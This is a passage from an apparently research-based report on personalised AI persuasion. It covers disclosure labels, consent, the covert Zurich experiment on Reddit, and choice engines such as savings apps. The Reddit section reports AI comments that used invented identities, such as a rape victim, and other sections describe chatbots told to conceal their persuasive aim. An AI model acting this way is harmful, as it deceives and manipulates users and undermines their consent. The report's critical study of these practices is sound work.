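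About half of the people with the labelled version said they hadn't noticed the link, and no more than four clicked it. Most people who saw adverts noticed that the chatbot mentioned brands, but didn't necessarily recognise this as advertising. One said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." More people asked the chatbot about the adverts, or told it to stop showing them, than clicked the link.

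People rated the chatbot with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than the one with no adverts, but they found the labelled version less trustworthy and more intrusive, and were less inclined to follow its suggestions. Each version had only about 60 users, and nobody had to buy anything, so the study provides little evidence about sales. But the labelled version's lower ratings show why a company might want its label to be easy to miss.

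The warning and "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment were more prominent, but they didn't significantly reduce purchases either. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the kind of disclosure used in online shops isn't enough for chatbots.

### Warnings about targeted political adverts

*Balancing perceptions of targeting* (Jansen and Krämer, 2023) points out that people often don't know an advert is targeted at them. A warning could solve that problem, but would it make the advert less persuasive?

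*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* describes three studies with 1,767 participants in total. Each person rated 15 political adverts that had appeared on Facebook. Ten matched the person's level of openness to experience, a personality trait, and five did not. Five of the matching adverts came with a pop-up, which in the later studies explained that the advert seemed to be written in a style tailored to appeal to the reader. People had to close the pop-up, so they were unlikely to miss it.

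In the three studies, people rated matching adverts 0.22, 0.15 and 0.17 points more persuasive than the others on a five-point scale. The warning reduced the ratings of matching adverts by 0.03, 0.03 and 0.06 points, and only the last reduction was statistically significant. The researchers treat all three reductions as practically zero because they had decided to do so for any effect smaller than about 0.13 points. But 0.13 points is more than half of the advantage from targeting in every study. The warnings may have removed between an eighth and a third of that advantage, so the results support the title's claim that warnings don't eliminate it, but not the stronger claim that they have no effect.

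The researchers suggest that some people may have taken the warning as confirmation that the advert suited them. Participants also knew that the targeting used answers they had given in a survey, which people tend to mind less than tracking across websites. The studies measured only ratings, not changes of opinion.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group a card with the AI label and three more facts: the chatbot had instructions to change the reader's opinion, it would argue for a particular policy, and it had been told to hide this aim. The card also quoted the instructions. In this group, support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two. The estimated effect of the card was a smaller rise in support for each of the 60 policies in the experiment.

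The third group argued back more in their heads, rated the chatbot as more manipulative and felt about 5 points colder towards it on a 100-point scale. They weren't significantly angrier, and they stayed in the conversation, writing slightly more messages than the group with no disclosure. This suggests they treated the chatbot as an opponent to question, which is roughly what someone who wants to protect people's judgement would hope for.

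The card disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Learning that a chatbot has been told to deceive you is unusually alarming, so a company whose chatbot was open about its purpose might see a smaller drop in persuasion. After being warned that the chatbot would try to change their minds, some participants may also have been reluctant to admit that it had. The researchers expect the effect to weaken if people see such notices every day.

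A company also has to describe its aim truthfully. If a chatbot has written instructions, an auditor can compare the disclosure with them. The saver's app may have no written instruction to sell the managed fund, only a formula that rewards revenue. An honest notice would have to read something like "We choose what you see according to how much we expect to earn from you."

### Why knowing about an influence may not undo it

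One reason is that the arguments can still persuade people. A saver who learns that the chatbot is designed to sell the managed fund has still heard that the fund holds no oil companies. If that is true and the saver cares about it, it remains a legitimate reason to buy. Researchers have found that false information can also continue to affect people's reasoning, even after they accept a correction.

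Another reason is that people can't see what they would have thought or chosen without the influence. To correct for it, they need to know which way it pushed them and roughly how far. They can't learn either from labels such as "An AI wrote this" or "this advert is tailored to you". If they are told a chatbot's aim, they at least know the direction.

An American experiment supports the idea that the direction of a disclosed bias matters. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 people talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Beforehand, some read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The stronger version of this warning, which included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, reduced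 the change in people's beliefs by 28% and made them argue more. Another group read only that AI models can be biased, not in which direction, and this warning reduced persuasion significantly less.

The e-book experiment doesn't fit this explanation well, since its labels identified which books the chatbot was promoting. Perhaps people with no strong preference between two novels saw no reason to resist.

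Even people who know which way they are being influenced have to guess by how much, and they may overcorrect. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, the chatbot was told to be truthful and argue for the consensus among economists, so by reducing its influence, the warning left people with more of their misconceptions. A disclosure that reduces influence protects people only if the influence was making their beliefs or choices worse.

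### Showing the alternative and training people

A company could show people the unpersonalised version next to the personalised one. The saver would see the three funds in their personalised order beside the order everyone else sees. This would supply the missing alternative, but none of the experiments described here tested it.

The comparison would probably work best for screens. The rushed default is easy to expose, because the second screen would have no box ticked. The low-mood reminder is harder, because the alternative is an evening with no reminder. A conversation has no single unpersonalised version after the first reply, because each reply depends on what the user has said. The comparison wouldn't expose the commission ranking, which is the same for every customer. To expose that, the app would have to show the funds in an order that doesn't depend on the provider's earnings, such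 as from lowest fee to highest.

Training people in advance has better evidence behind it, but only for helping them recognise targeted adverts. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* reports two experiments with 828 participants in total. Filling in a short questionnaire about their own personality made people up to 26 percentage points better at identifying adverts targeted at them. Reading a description of the relevant trait didn't help, so people seem to have needed to think about themselves. The experiments didn't test whether recognising the adverts made them less persuasive, and the studies of pop-ups suggest that people can know an advert is targeted and still find it almost as persuasive as they otherwise would.

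A chatbot could also answer questions about its own adverts, since many users in the study by Tang and colleagues turned to the chatbot for information. A company could ensure that its chatbot truthfully answers obvious questions such as "Are you being paid to recommend this?" This would help people who are already suspicious, but not those who haven't noticed anything to ask about.

### Protection and respect

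A company may owe people information even if it doesn't change what they think or do. Suppose the saver learns that the provider earns a commission on the managed fund, thinks it over and buys the fund anyway. The saver has still made the decision knowing a relevant fact.

On this view, AI labels shouldn't be abandoned just because they fail to reduce persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues note that labels may help people decide what to read, which their experiment didn't measure. Some people also want to know whether they are confiding in a person or a machine. But respect requires more than an AI label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that covert influence is objectionable because it conceals a purpose, and a label that identifies only the source doesn't reveal that purpose.

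It also matters whether the information reaches people. If a company puts a "Sponsored" link where half its users don't notice it, the company has published the information without informing those users.

Disclosure also does not make every kind of influence respectful. If the saver's app admitted, "We sent this tonight because you seem to be feeling low," the provider would still be exploiting the saver's mood, only openly. Few companies would want to send that message. In the British experiment, people who learned of the chatbot's aim judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, so disclosure could damage a company's reputation. A duty to disclose might therefore discourage the practice and protect even savers who never read the notice, though none of these experiments measured how companies would respond.

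## Can people consent to automated persuasion?

People can consent to some automated persuasion, such as a savings reminder they set up. But pressing "I agree" when an app first opens isn't valid consent to everything the app later does to influence them. Consent matters because it can make an otherwise wrong act acceptable, as with surgery. The low-mood reminder would be much harder to object to if the saver had validly agreed to it.

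### What valid consent requires

*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes ordinary consent as limited, in that people agree to a particular purpose, with a reasonable idea of what may follow, and can change their minds. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) reviews the stricter rules for medical studies in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers. They must explain the risks in understandable language, allow time for questions, apply no undue pressure, and let volunteers leave without penalty.

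This gives five conditions, and the saver's app could fail all of them.

| Condition | What the saver needs | How the app could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information | To know what the app varies and what it maximises | The terms promise "a personalised experience" and don't mention the €4 the provider earns |
| Understanding | To grasp what this could lead to | The saver doesn't realise that an app can infer a low mood from messages |
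| Voluntariness | To be able to refuse without losing something important | Refusing personalisation means closing the account |
| Specificity | To agree to this use and not to any use | Permission to check transactions for fraud also covers sales messages |
| Freedom to withdraw | To be able to stop easily at any time | The setting is four menus deep and the old profile stays in use |

The AFM notes that people often accept cookies and terms routinely, without understanding what they are agreeing to. Frequent requests wear them down, and many requests use vague language or misleading buttons. Most consent screens are therefore poor at informing people and ensuring they understand, even before persuasion is involved.

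An app that learns by trial and error adds another problem, because the provider may not know in advance which techniques it will find. *Can AI be Consentful?* concludes that AI and traditional consent are partly incompatible in principle. That seems too strong, since patients can consent to a drug trial with unknown side effects, though they need to know the limits of what might happen. The provider could set such limits by promising, for example, that the app may change the order and wording but will never use the saver's mood.

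### Why pressing "I agree" isn't enough

The consent screen is a choice environment, and the provider can optimise it like any other. Suppose half of savers agree when the screen has two equally prominent buttons. The provider tests 20 designs and keeps one that gets 80% to agree. If everyone who accepts the plain screen would also accept the new one, 30 of every 80 savers who agree do so only because of the design, and the provider can't tell which ones. Personalising the screen makes this worse, because the app can show a pre-ticked box to savers who are in a hurry. As with Carolyn's counter, no design is neutral, but equally prominent buttons with no box pre-ticked would be a reasonable standard.

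Agreeing to the use of data also isn't agreeing to a persuasion technique. A saver who lets the app read their transactions so that it can warn them before they overdraw has let it learn when they are short of money, but hasn't agreed to see a loan advert on that day. The AFM adds that even people who have consented and know that personalisation is happening may not know which data and logic produced the choices they see.

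The third difficulty is that a system can change what people want and so produce the approval that the company later cites. If the app shows savers stories about star fund managers for a month and then asks whether they are happy with its recommendations, the stories may be part of the reason they say yes. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), which is about social robots, argues that hidden influence can undermine consent however well informed the user is, because the decision is not really theirs.

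Taken literally, this objection would rule out most consent, since parents, friends and adverts shape everyone's preferences without their noticing. It is much stronger when the company asking for consent also created the preference. A provider could reduce the problem by asking for consent before the influence begins. It could also ask a randomly chosen group of savers who never saw the stories, and check whether they approve as often as those who did.

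### Better forms of consent

#### Agreeing to a purpose

People don't want to approve every message, and they would stop reading the requests if asked each time. A saver could instead agree to a purpose, such as "help me put aside €200 a month", much as a patient agrees to an operation without approving each stitch.

Consent to a purpose fails if the purpose is vague. "Help me invest" covers selling the saver the managed fund. Even a precise purpose doesn't limit the methods, so the app might get the saver to €200 by frightening them with invented stories about poverty in old age. Such consent works only if the provider also rules out some methods and rewards the software for achieving the saver's goal instead of the provider's.

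#### Influence people set up for themselves

One of the AFM's fictional examples is a banking app that tells a customer their salary has arrived and reminds them of their savings goal. If the customer chose the goal and asked for the reminder, this is probably the clearest case of valid consent to automated influence. The bank times the message for when it is most likely to work, which is what the customer wanted.

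It can still go wrong. The provider may add a link to the managed fund, which the saver didn't ask for. The app may have suggested the goal and filled in the amount, so the saver "chose" it only by not changing the default. Or the saver may have lost their job since setting the goal.

A saver's wish to be reminded can also conflict with a later wish to ignore the reminder. An instant off switch lets the later wish override the earlier one, but it is less useful to someone who wanted help resisting temptation. A one-day delay before the reminder turns off might suit that person, provided they chose the delay too.

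#### Control at any time

The AFM recommends letting people turn personalisation on or off whenever they like, separately for each application. They should have accessible settings, clear explanations and a way to return to a version without personalisation. This would make consent more specific and easier to withdraw, and would let people check whether personalisation helps them.

The default matters a lot, because many savers will never open the settings. The provider also designs the unpersonalised version and could make it tedious to use. Separate controls for the order, the reminders and the chatbot would be more precise than one switch, but would bring back the fatigue of constant requests. Turning personalisation off wouldn't remove the commission ranking, which is the same for everyone, or undo any taste for managed funds the saver has already acquired.

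As well as supporting user control, the AFM says firms should refrain from personalisation that doesn't serve the customer's interest, which protects people who never change their settings.

#### Approval that is imagined or comes later

A bank that spots a suspicious payment may text the customer without having asked permission, and can reasonably assume that the customer would have agreed. But a company can also easily assume such hypothetical consent when it suits the company's interests.

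Later approval is better evidence of consent if people have learned how they were persuaded. In the e-book experiment, most people who had kept their book still kept it after learning how the chatbot had steered them. But their approval can't count as consent from the people who then gave up their book. Some may also have kept the book because they couldn't be bothered to reconsider. And people can be glad of an outcome but still resent how someone brought it about.

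### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, describes how they randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. For the personalised condition, a language model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Models then drafted 16 replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and one of the researchers' accounts posted it, typically after about 15 minutes.

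| Condition | What the reply was based on | Share earning a delta (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 16.8% (12–23%) |
| Personalised | The post and the inferred attributes | 18.0% (13–25%) |
| Community-aligned | The post, using a model trained on earlier successful replies | 9.0% (5–14%) |
| Human baseline | Ordinary members' replies | 2.7% (2–3%) |

The gain from tailoring was 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way, based on 478 posts, or about 160 per condition. The experiment therefore found no clear benefit from profiling people, though it could have missed a fairly large one.

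The lead over humans is much bigger but harder to interpret, because the researchers didn't randomly assign posts to human or AI replies. They also skipped posts that needed recent knowledge, and dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts they had replied to because those posts later disappeared.

Some of the AI's replies also used invented identities. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) report that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The users had not given informed consent or agreed to donate their data, but iAfrica reports that the researchers told the models in their instructions that the users had done both.

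#### The researchers' defence

The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) quotes the researchers' main argument that people who have agreed to take part in an experiment can't show how users behave when they don't suspect anything, which is the situation a malicious persuader would exploit. Earlier experiments, they said, had mostly used paid participants in artificial settings. They also pointed out that members of this forum ask for counterarguments, said they had checked every comment for harm, and apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI.

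The university's ethics committee had warned the researchers that the study would be exceptionally challenging. It advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The moderators say the researchers later replaced the values-based arguments the committee had approved with personalised ones, without consulting it again.

#### The community's objection and the outcome

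The moderators said they would have refused permission. They wrote, "People do not come here to discuss their views with AI or to be ..." They objected to the profiling and argued that such experiments harm communities as well as individuals. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether the forum can still serve its purpose if members suspect they are arguing with bots.

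The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university, which formally warned the lead researcher but defended publication because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal. In late April the moderators told the forum. Reddit then banned the accounts and prepared legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

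#### What the comments contained

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the AI's comments, which Reddit let the moderators release. In 42.9%, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own, such as a profession or a trauma. In 46.1%, it referred to the identity of the person it was answering or of some other group, and in 67.2% it did at least one of these. Disagreement or correction appeared in 93.3%.

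A language model labelled the comments, and its definition of targeting was broad. A mention of "teenagers" counted, for example, so the 46.1% doesn't measure how often the AI used someone's personal profile. The release also doesn't show which comments came from the personalised condition. But the figure for claimed identities is high enough to show that the invented identities were more than a few lapses. The researchers had checked every comment and evidently didn't regard such claims as harmful.

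### Would asking have ruined the experiment?

Sen and colleagues list the conditions for an ethics board to waive consent under American rules. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, the study must be impracticable without the waiver, and participants should get relevant information afterwards where appropriate. These rules didn't bind the Zurich study, but they are a useful test of it. The researchers' defence depends mostly on the claim that the study would have been impracticable with consent.

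That claim is only partly right. Members of r/ChangeMyView already knew that people would try to persuade them, since they had asked for it. They didn't know that some of the commenters were AI, that a model had profiled them, or that the life stories were false. In the British label experiment, telling people they were talking to an AI barely changed its influence, so revealing that alone might not have mattered much. It would have mattered for the invented stories, because readers would have known that a language model could not be a rape survivor. Asking for consent would therefore have removed the effect the researchers were measuring to the extent that it depended on those false stories.

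People can also agree to take part in a study without knowing every detail. Several other experiments have used this approach:

- Hackenburg and colleagues obtained informed consent for their comparison of AI with expert persuaders, but didn't say whether each partner was a person or a machine.
- Shen and colleagues obtained consent, hid the chatbot's goal during the conversation and revealed it at the end.
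- *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a study that told people they would be talking to a human-like AI but not which strategies it would use. The researchers revealed those in stages during an interview, and participants could then withdraw their data.
- Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, and still measured covert persuasion over eight weeks.

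The Zurich researchers could have recruited volunteers for a similar forum and warned them that, over several months, some replies might come from AI with false identities. Volunteers may differ from other users, though, and the warning would have made some of them suspicious. The study would probably have underestimated how well AI persuades people who suspect nothing, but that estimate would still have been useful.

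Asking for consent undermines some other experiments more. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) describes researchers who inflated public popularity figures for software, such as download counts, to see whether more people would download it. They argue that full prior consent would have destroyed the study's realism. This argument is more convincing, because a developer who knows that the count may be fake has a good reason to ignore it. The deception was also much milder.

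Even valid individual consent might not have been enough on Reddit, because other members read the same threads. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines may also need to require researchers to consult the community. Moderators can't consent on behalf of four million people, but they can say what members expect when they join. They could have corrected the researchers' wrong guess about what the forum would tolerate.

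The saver's provider runs a similar experiment whenever its app tries a new message on some customers to see whether sales rise. A company doesn't normally need a research ethics committee's approval for this, and its customers have no moderators to object on their behalf.

### What people say they accept

The AFM's review of research on public attitudes finds that people often accept personalised services but are more negative about the data collection behind them. They like relevance and convenience, and dislike personalisation that is unexpectedly detailed or feels like surveillance. In a global survey by the consultancy Accenture, which the AFM cites, 62% of consumers were open to using a financial AI assistant, but this doesn't mean they would accept one that earns a commission.

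People say that privacy matters to them and then give their data away. Companies may take this as evidence that people don't mind, but people could equally be tired of consent requests or see no practical way to refuse.

In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK about a political campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. The campaign aimed either to inform or to persuade them, and used either a human or an AI chatbot. The table shows how much each feature changed their ratings on a seven-point scale. An asterisk marks a difference that isn't statistically significant.

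| Rating | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) | AI instead of a human (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| The outreach is acceptable | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| It threatens my freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| I would avoid such campaigns in future | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
| I think worse of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
| I would take part | −0.18* / −0.23 | +0.02* / −0.03* |

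People disliked both persuasion and AI, for somewhat different reasons. An intention to persuade made the outreach feel much more like a threat to their freedom, while using AI did more damage to the organisation's reputation. The researchers found no sign that the combination was worse than the two effects added together, although they had expected it to be. In the UK, some of the combined effects were smaller than the sum.

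Participants were reacting to a description and didn't have to talk to a campaign. The experiment also didn't vary personalisation, so it can't show whether people would object more to a chatbot that had a profile of them. The averages also hide differences between people. In the UK, those who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively well to the idea of talking to an AI instead of a person.

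The last row matters most for consent. Using AI made people find the outreach less acceptable but didn't make them less willing to take part. A company therefore can't infer from the number of people who use its chatbot that they approve of it.

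## Can tailored influence serve the person it targets?

Tailored influence can benefit the person it targets. Well-timed alerts have saved people bank charges, and conversations with chatbots have weakened belief in conspiracy theories. However, most of the experiments behind these results didn't test whether the tailoring made the difference. A system may also be designed to produce outcomes that the person doesn't consider beneficial.

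### The case for choice engines

The defence of tailored influence starts from Carolyn's problem, which is that no arrangement of options is neutral, so the provider can only decide which influence to have. People also differ, so an arrangement that suits most of them will be wrong for the rest.

Sunstein (2024) describes in *Brave New World?* how measures that treat everyone alike can miss the people who need them. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on people who struggle with it. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same problem, and people would pay about $1 on average to avoid seeing them. Reports on home energy use save households money on average, but some households would pay not to receive them. A measure can therefore improve the average choice and still make many people worse off.

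Sunstein's solution is the choice engine, software that asks people about their circumstances and preferences and then recommends options. It might tell a driver that a car costing $800 more would save $8,000 over ten years, and label three cars as good, better and best for that driver. The driver remains free to ignore the ranking. The engine would supply missing information and counteract biases such as present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to the future. Sunstein (2026) adds in *Liberal AI* that personalisation helps such engines respect freedom of choice, because people care about different things.

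The argument is especially strong for defaults, because many people never change them. Sunstein suggests that employers could use what they know about each employee to enrol them in the retirement plan most likely to suit them. Suppose the index fund suits 60% of savers and the bond fund suits the other 40%, who will need their money soon. Suppose also that 70% of savers in each group keep whatever the app preselects, and the rest find the right fund themselves. If the app preselects the index fund for everyone, 28% of savers end up in the wrong fund. If it chooses a default for each saver and is right 90% of the time, only 7% do, so a provider that could tailor the default but refused would leave an extra 21% of its customers in the wrong fund.

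These numbers are invented, and the advantage disappears if the app is right only 60% of the time. The calculation also treats both mistakes as equally bad, although it may be worse to put next year's rent into shares than to invest a pension too cautiously. Still, a personalised default interferes less than banning the index fund, which would protect savers who need their money soon but take the fund away from everyone it suits.

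### Overdraft alerts

In *Using AI and Behavioral Finance to Cope with Limited Attention*, Ben-David, Mintz and Sade (2025) tested alerts in Mint, a personal finance app whose software predicted which users were likely to overdraw their bank accounts in the coming week. Over four months in 2018, they randomly assigned 39,607 of these users to receive no alert or one of three emails (Ben-David, Mintz and Sade, 2020 working paper).

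Mint's usual email reduced the number of overdraft fees by 5.3% in the week after the first alert. A simpler email about avoiding fees reduced it by 9.25%. Over the four months, the usual email saved the average user $9.33, and the simpler one saved $25.16. An equally simple email about saving money saved $13.85.

The alerts mainly helped people with medium and high incomes. Ben-David and colleagues suggest that people in financial difficulty may find it harder to act on a warning, which makes sense if they have no other money to move into the account.

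Everyone in a group got the same wording, and only the choice of whom to alert and when depended on the individual. Nobody got reminders on a fixed schedule, so the experiment can't show how much the predictions added. Simplifying the email more than doubled the savings and required no personal data. An overdraft alert does need some personal data, since a warning is useless to someone with €10,000 in the account, but it may not need much.

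British banks reduced customers' overdraft charges with a simpler system, automatic enrolment in "just-in-time" text alerts. In *Sending out an SMS*, Grubb, Kelly and colleagues (2024) found that enrolment cut charges for unarranged overdrafts and unpaid items by 17% to 19%, and charges for arranged overdrafts by 4% to 8%. Earlier warnings brought no statistically significant extra benefit. The banks gave everyone the same default, and an alert triggered by a customer's balance doesn't require a profile of their personality or habits.

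### Correcting false beliefs

The 20% fall in conspiracy beliefs mentioned earlier comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Personalisation was an obvious possible explanation, because the chatbot responded to each person's own theory and reasons.

The same researchers later changed the conversation in several ways to see what mattered. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, report these results from the first of two experiments:

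| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The researchers told people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI gave much shorter replies | 13.8 |
| The AI had instructions not to use evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

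The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so there may be smaller differences in the first five rows. The last row is clearly different. In that condition, the chatbot still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories and appeals to feeling instead of evidence.

In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single message and 1.4 after a chat about something else. The single message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, so most of the benefit didn't depend on dialogue. But every version that used evidence, including the single message, was tailored to the person's own theory, so neither experiment can show what tailoring contributed.

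Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, come closer to an answer. Within days of the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, they had some people discuss their conspiracy theory with a chatbot and gave others a fixed list of 15 facts. The conversations reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the lists. Some of that advantage may come from tailoring, because a fixed list can't anticipate everyone's reasons. However, the chatbot was also instructed to persuade people, and it talked with them for about seven minutes. A fairer comparison would give people as much argument as a conversation contains, but written for somebody else with a similar theory.

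The benefit also depends on the chatbot being right. In 34 conversations, it wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered. The researchers add that the same approach could be used to strengthen conspiracy beliefs.

### Calming political disagreements

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, randomly assigned 811 Americans to one of two chatbots that discussed support for Ukraine. One tried to move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale, and the other was supposed to be neutral. The first reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points compared with the second, and an effect remained a month later. But the neutral chatbot had instructions to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinions, which may have widened the gap between the two groups.

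In a second experiment, on immigration, 838 people talked to a chatbot, talked to a person who could earn a bonus for persuading them, or read a fixed text containing the same arguments. All three methods reduced polarisation by roughly 10 points, with no significant difference between them. People felt the chatbot addressed their concerns better, but tailoring produced no detectable gain.

Tailoring can also make such messages worse. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) tested 36 ways of generating replies to toxic political comments on Reddit. Some replies that drew on the conversation and the commenter's earlier posts got better ratings than generic ones, but several other kinds of tailoring lowered them. The raters judged how persuasive the replies seemed, not whether the commenters behaved better. Cima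 and colleagues cite a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which replies tailored to hateful posts increased toxicity, while a generic warning reduced later hateful posting.

The researchers in these experiments also assume that their goal is good for the person. Giving up a false belief usually is good for someone, but moving to the middle of an opinion scale may not be, because a person at one end may have thought carefully about Ukraine and be right.

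### Who decides what is good for the saver?

A choice engine has to distinguish mistakes from preferences. Sunstein cites a study in which car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as if it were worth only 16 to 39 cents, which looks like present bias. But he also cites research showing that buyers responded to changes in petrol prices, and that telling them more about fuel costs didn't change which cars they bought. Perhaps they knew the costs and cared more about something else.

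*Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, a review of a book by Sunstein, makes the related criticism that his behavioural economics is in tension with the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central authority can gather everything individuals know about their own circumstances. For example, a saver may be keeping cash because they expect to lose their job, and may not have told the app.

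A defender can reply that the app can avoid clearly bad options without identifying the best one. Sunstein admits that it may be hard to find the right retirement plan for a particular person, but thinks employers can rule out many plans. If two funds track the same index and one charges three times as much, hardly anyone has a reason to want the expensive one. Savers can also enter when they will need the money, so the app doesn't have to infer it. This reply works better for fees than for risk, because sensible people disagree about how much risk to take.

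### What if the system shapes the saver's judgement?

Thaler and Sunstein's standard is that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard becomes circular if a savings app shapes how the saver judges, even though it seems to leave the decision with the saver.

A choice engine steers people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and free of bias. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critique of *Liberal AI*, objects that the engine has to define what counts as a bias, and that its recommendations affect what people want next time. After enough rounds, people may want whatever the engine recommends, and their satisfaction would no longer show that it has served them well.

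The provider could avoid this circularity by judging the app against something the app can't influence, such as the fees paid and whether the money was available when the saver needed it. The safeguards suggested for consent would also help. The provider could record savers' goals before the app makes any recommendation, then later compare their goals with those of a random group who used a plain version. That comparison would show whether the app changes people's goals on average. It wouldn't show whether a particular saver changed their mind because of the app or because they had a child, and it wouldn't show which set of goals was better.

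### Does constant help weaken the ability to choose?

Cosmos Institute also draws on John Stuart Mill's view that judgement, like a muscle, improves only with use. Someone who follows good recommendations for ten years may get better results each time but lose the ability to choose well without help. The essay cites a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students using ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower in exams taken without it.

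Students do practice work to learn, though, whereas most savers choose a fund because they want money later. They already rely on doctors and accountants, and may prefer to use their judgement on their work or their children. A single default for everyone doesn't give them any more practice at choosing than a personalised one does.

Even so, savers who have stopped thinking about their investments are less likely to notice if the app starts serving the provider instead. The app could reduce this risk by explaining the trade-off and asking for their view before making a recommendation, but that would take more of their time, and they use the app partly to save time.

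### Who pays for the advice?

Sunstein accepts that some choice engines may be "fiendish", helping the provider at the customer's expense. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, and it suggested ten tactics, such as showing buyers even more expensive cars first. A provider that knows a person's biases can use that knowledge to correct them or to exploit them. The €4 commission example showed that a more accurate profile only makes the app better at reaching the goal its owner has set.

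The overdraft experiment avoided this conflict because the banks, not Mint, collected the fees. A bank that sends the same alert gives up some of its own income. The result therefore shows what is possible when the sender has little to lose by helping, but it is weaker evidence about a provider that earns most from the option that is worst for the user.

The provider could remove the conflict by charging every saver the same amount whichever fund they choose, or by letting an independent company run the choice engine. Sunstein also wants legal safeguards, such as limits on hidden fees and on options that are worse than another in every respect. These measures answer the objection if somebody outside the company can check what the software maximises, so that savers don't have to trust the provider's own account.

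### Different options for different groups

Personalisation can also give whole groups worse options. Suppose the app learns that women have chosen bond funds more often than men, and starts preselecting them for women. If shares return 5% a year and bonds 2%, a woman who saves €200 a month for 30 years would end up with about €98,000 in bonds instead of €163,000 in shares. Because many women would keep the default, the new data would seem to confirm that women prefer bonds. Deleting sex from the profile might not help, since the app could pick up the same pattern from job titles or purchases. The saver probably wouldn't notice, because she doesn't see what the app shows to men.

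Giving everyone the same thing isn't automatically fair either. Mint sent the same emails to rich and poor users, and the better-off gained more from them. Some differences in treatment are justified. For example, someone who will retire in two years has good reason to take less risk than someone who will retire in 30.

The provider therefore needs to check whether people with the same goals and finances get different options, and whether some groups do systematically worse. Checking this may require data on sex or ethnicity that savers would rather not share. The provider could ask volunteers for this information and keep it out of the recommendation software, though volunteers may not be typical.

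### What a defender and a critic could both accept

A careful defender and a careful critic could probably both accept a personalised default in the saver's app under these conditions:

- The saver has chosen the goal and asked for help with it.
- The provider earns the same amount whichever fund the saver picks.
- The app bases the default on a few relevant facts that the saver has stated, such as when they will need the money, and shows those facts next to the default. It doesn't use signs of haste or low mood.
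- The saver can change the fund or switch to the standard version in one step.
- An outside auditor can check what the software maximises and how different groups fare.
- The personalised default serves savers better than the best single default in a randomised test, judged by fees, access to their money and the goals they recorded at the start.

The last condition matters because personalisation has drawbacks even when nobody abuses it. It requires personal data, makes the app harder to audit and can treat groups unequally. If one well-chosen default works just as well, the provider has no good reason to expose savers to those drawbacks.

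The defender and the critic would still disagree about how much the app should do, and more data on returns wouldn't settle the question. Suppose the app correctly predicts that a saver is likely to sell in a panic when the market falls, and could add a one-day delay to the sale. The defender would probably support the delay if savers who had it ended up with more money and were glad of it. The critic might accept it only if the saver had asked for it in advance, because the critic thinks making one's own financial decisions has value even when they turn out badly.

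## What do laws and company rules forbid?

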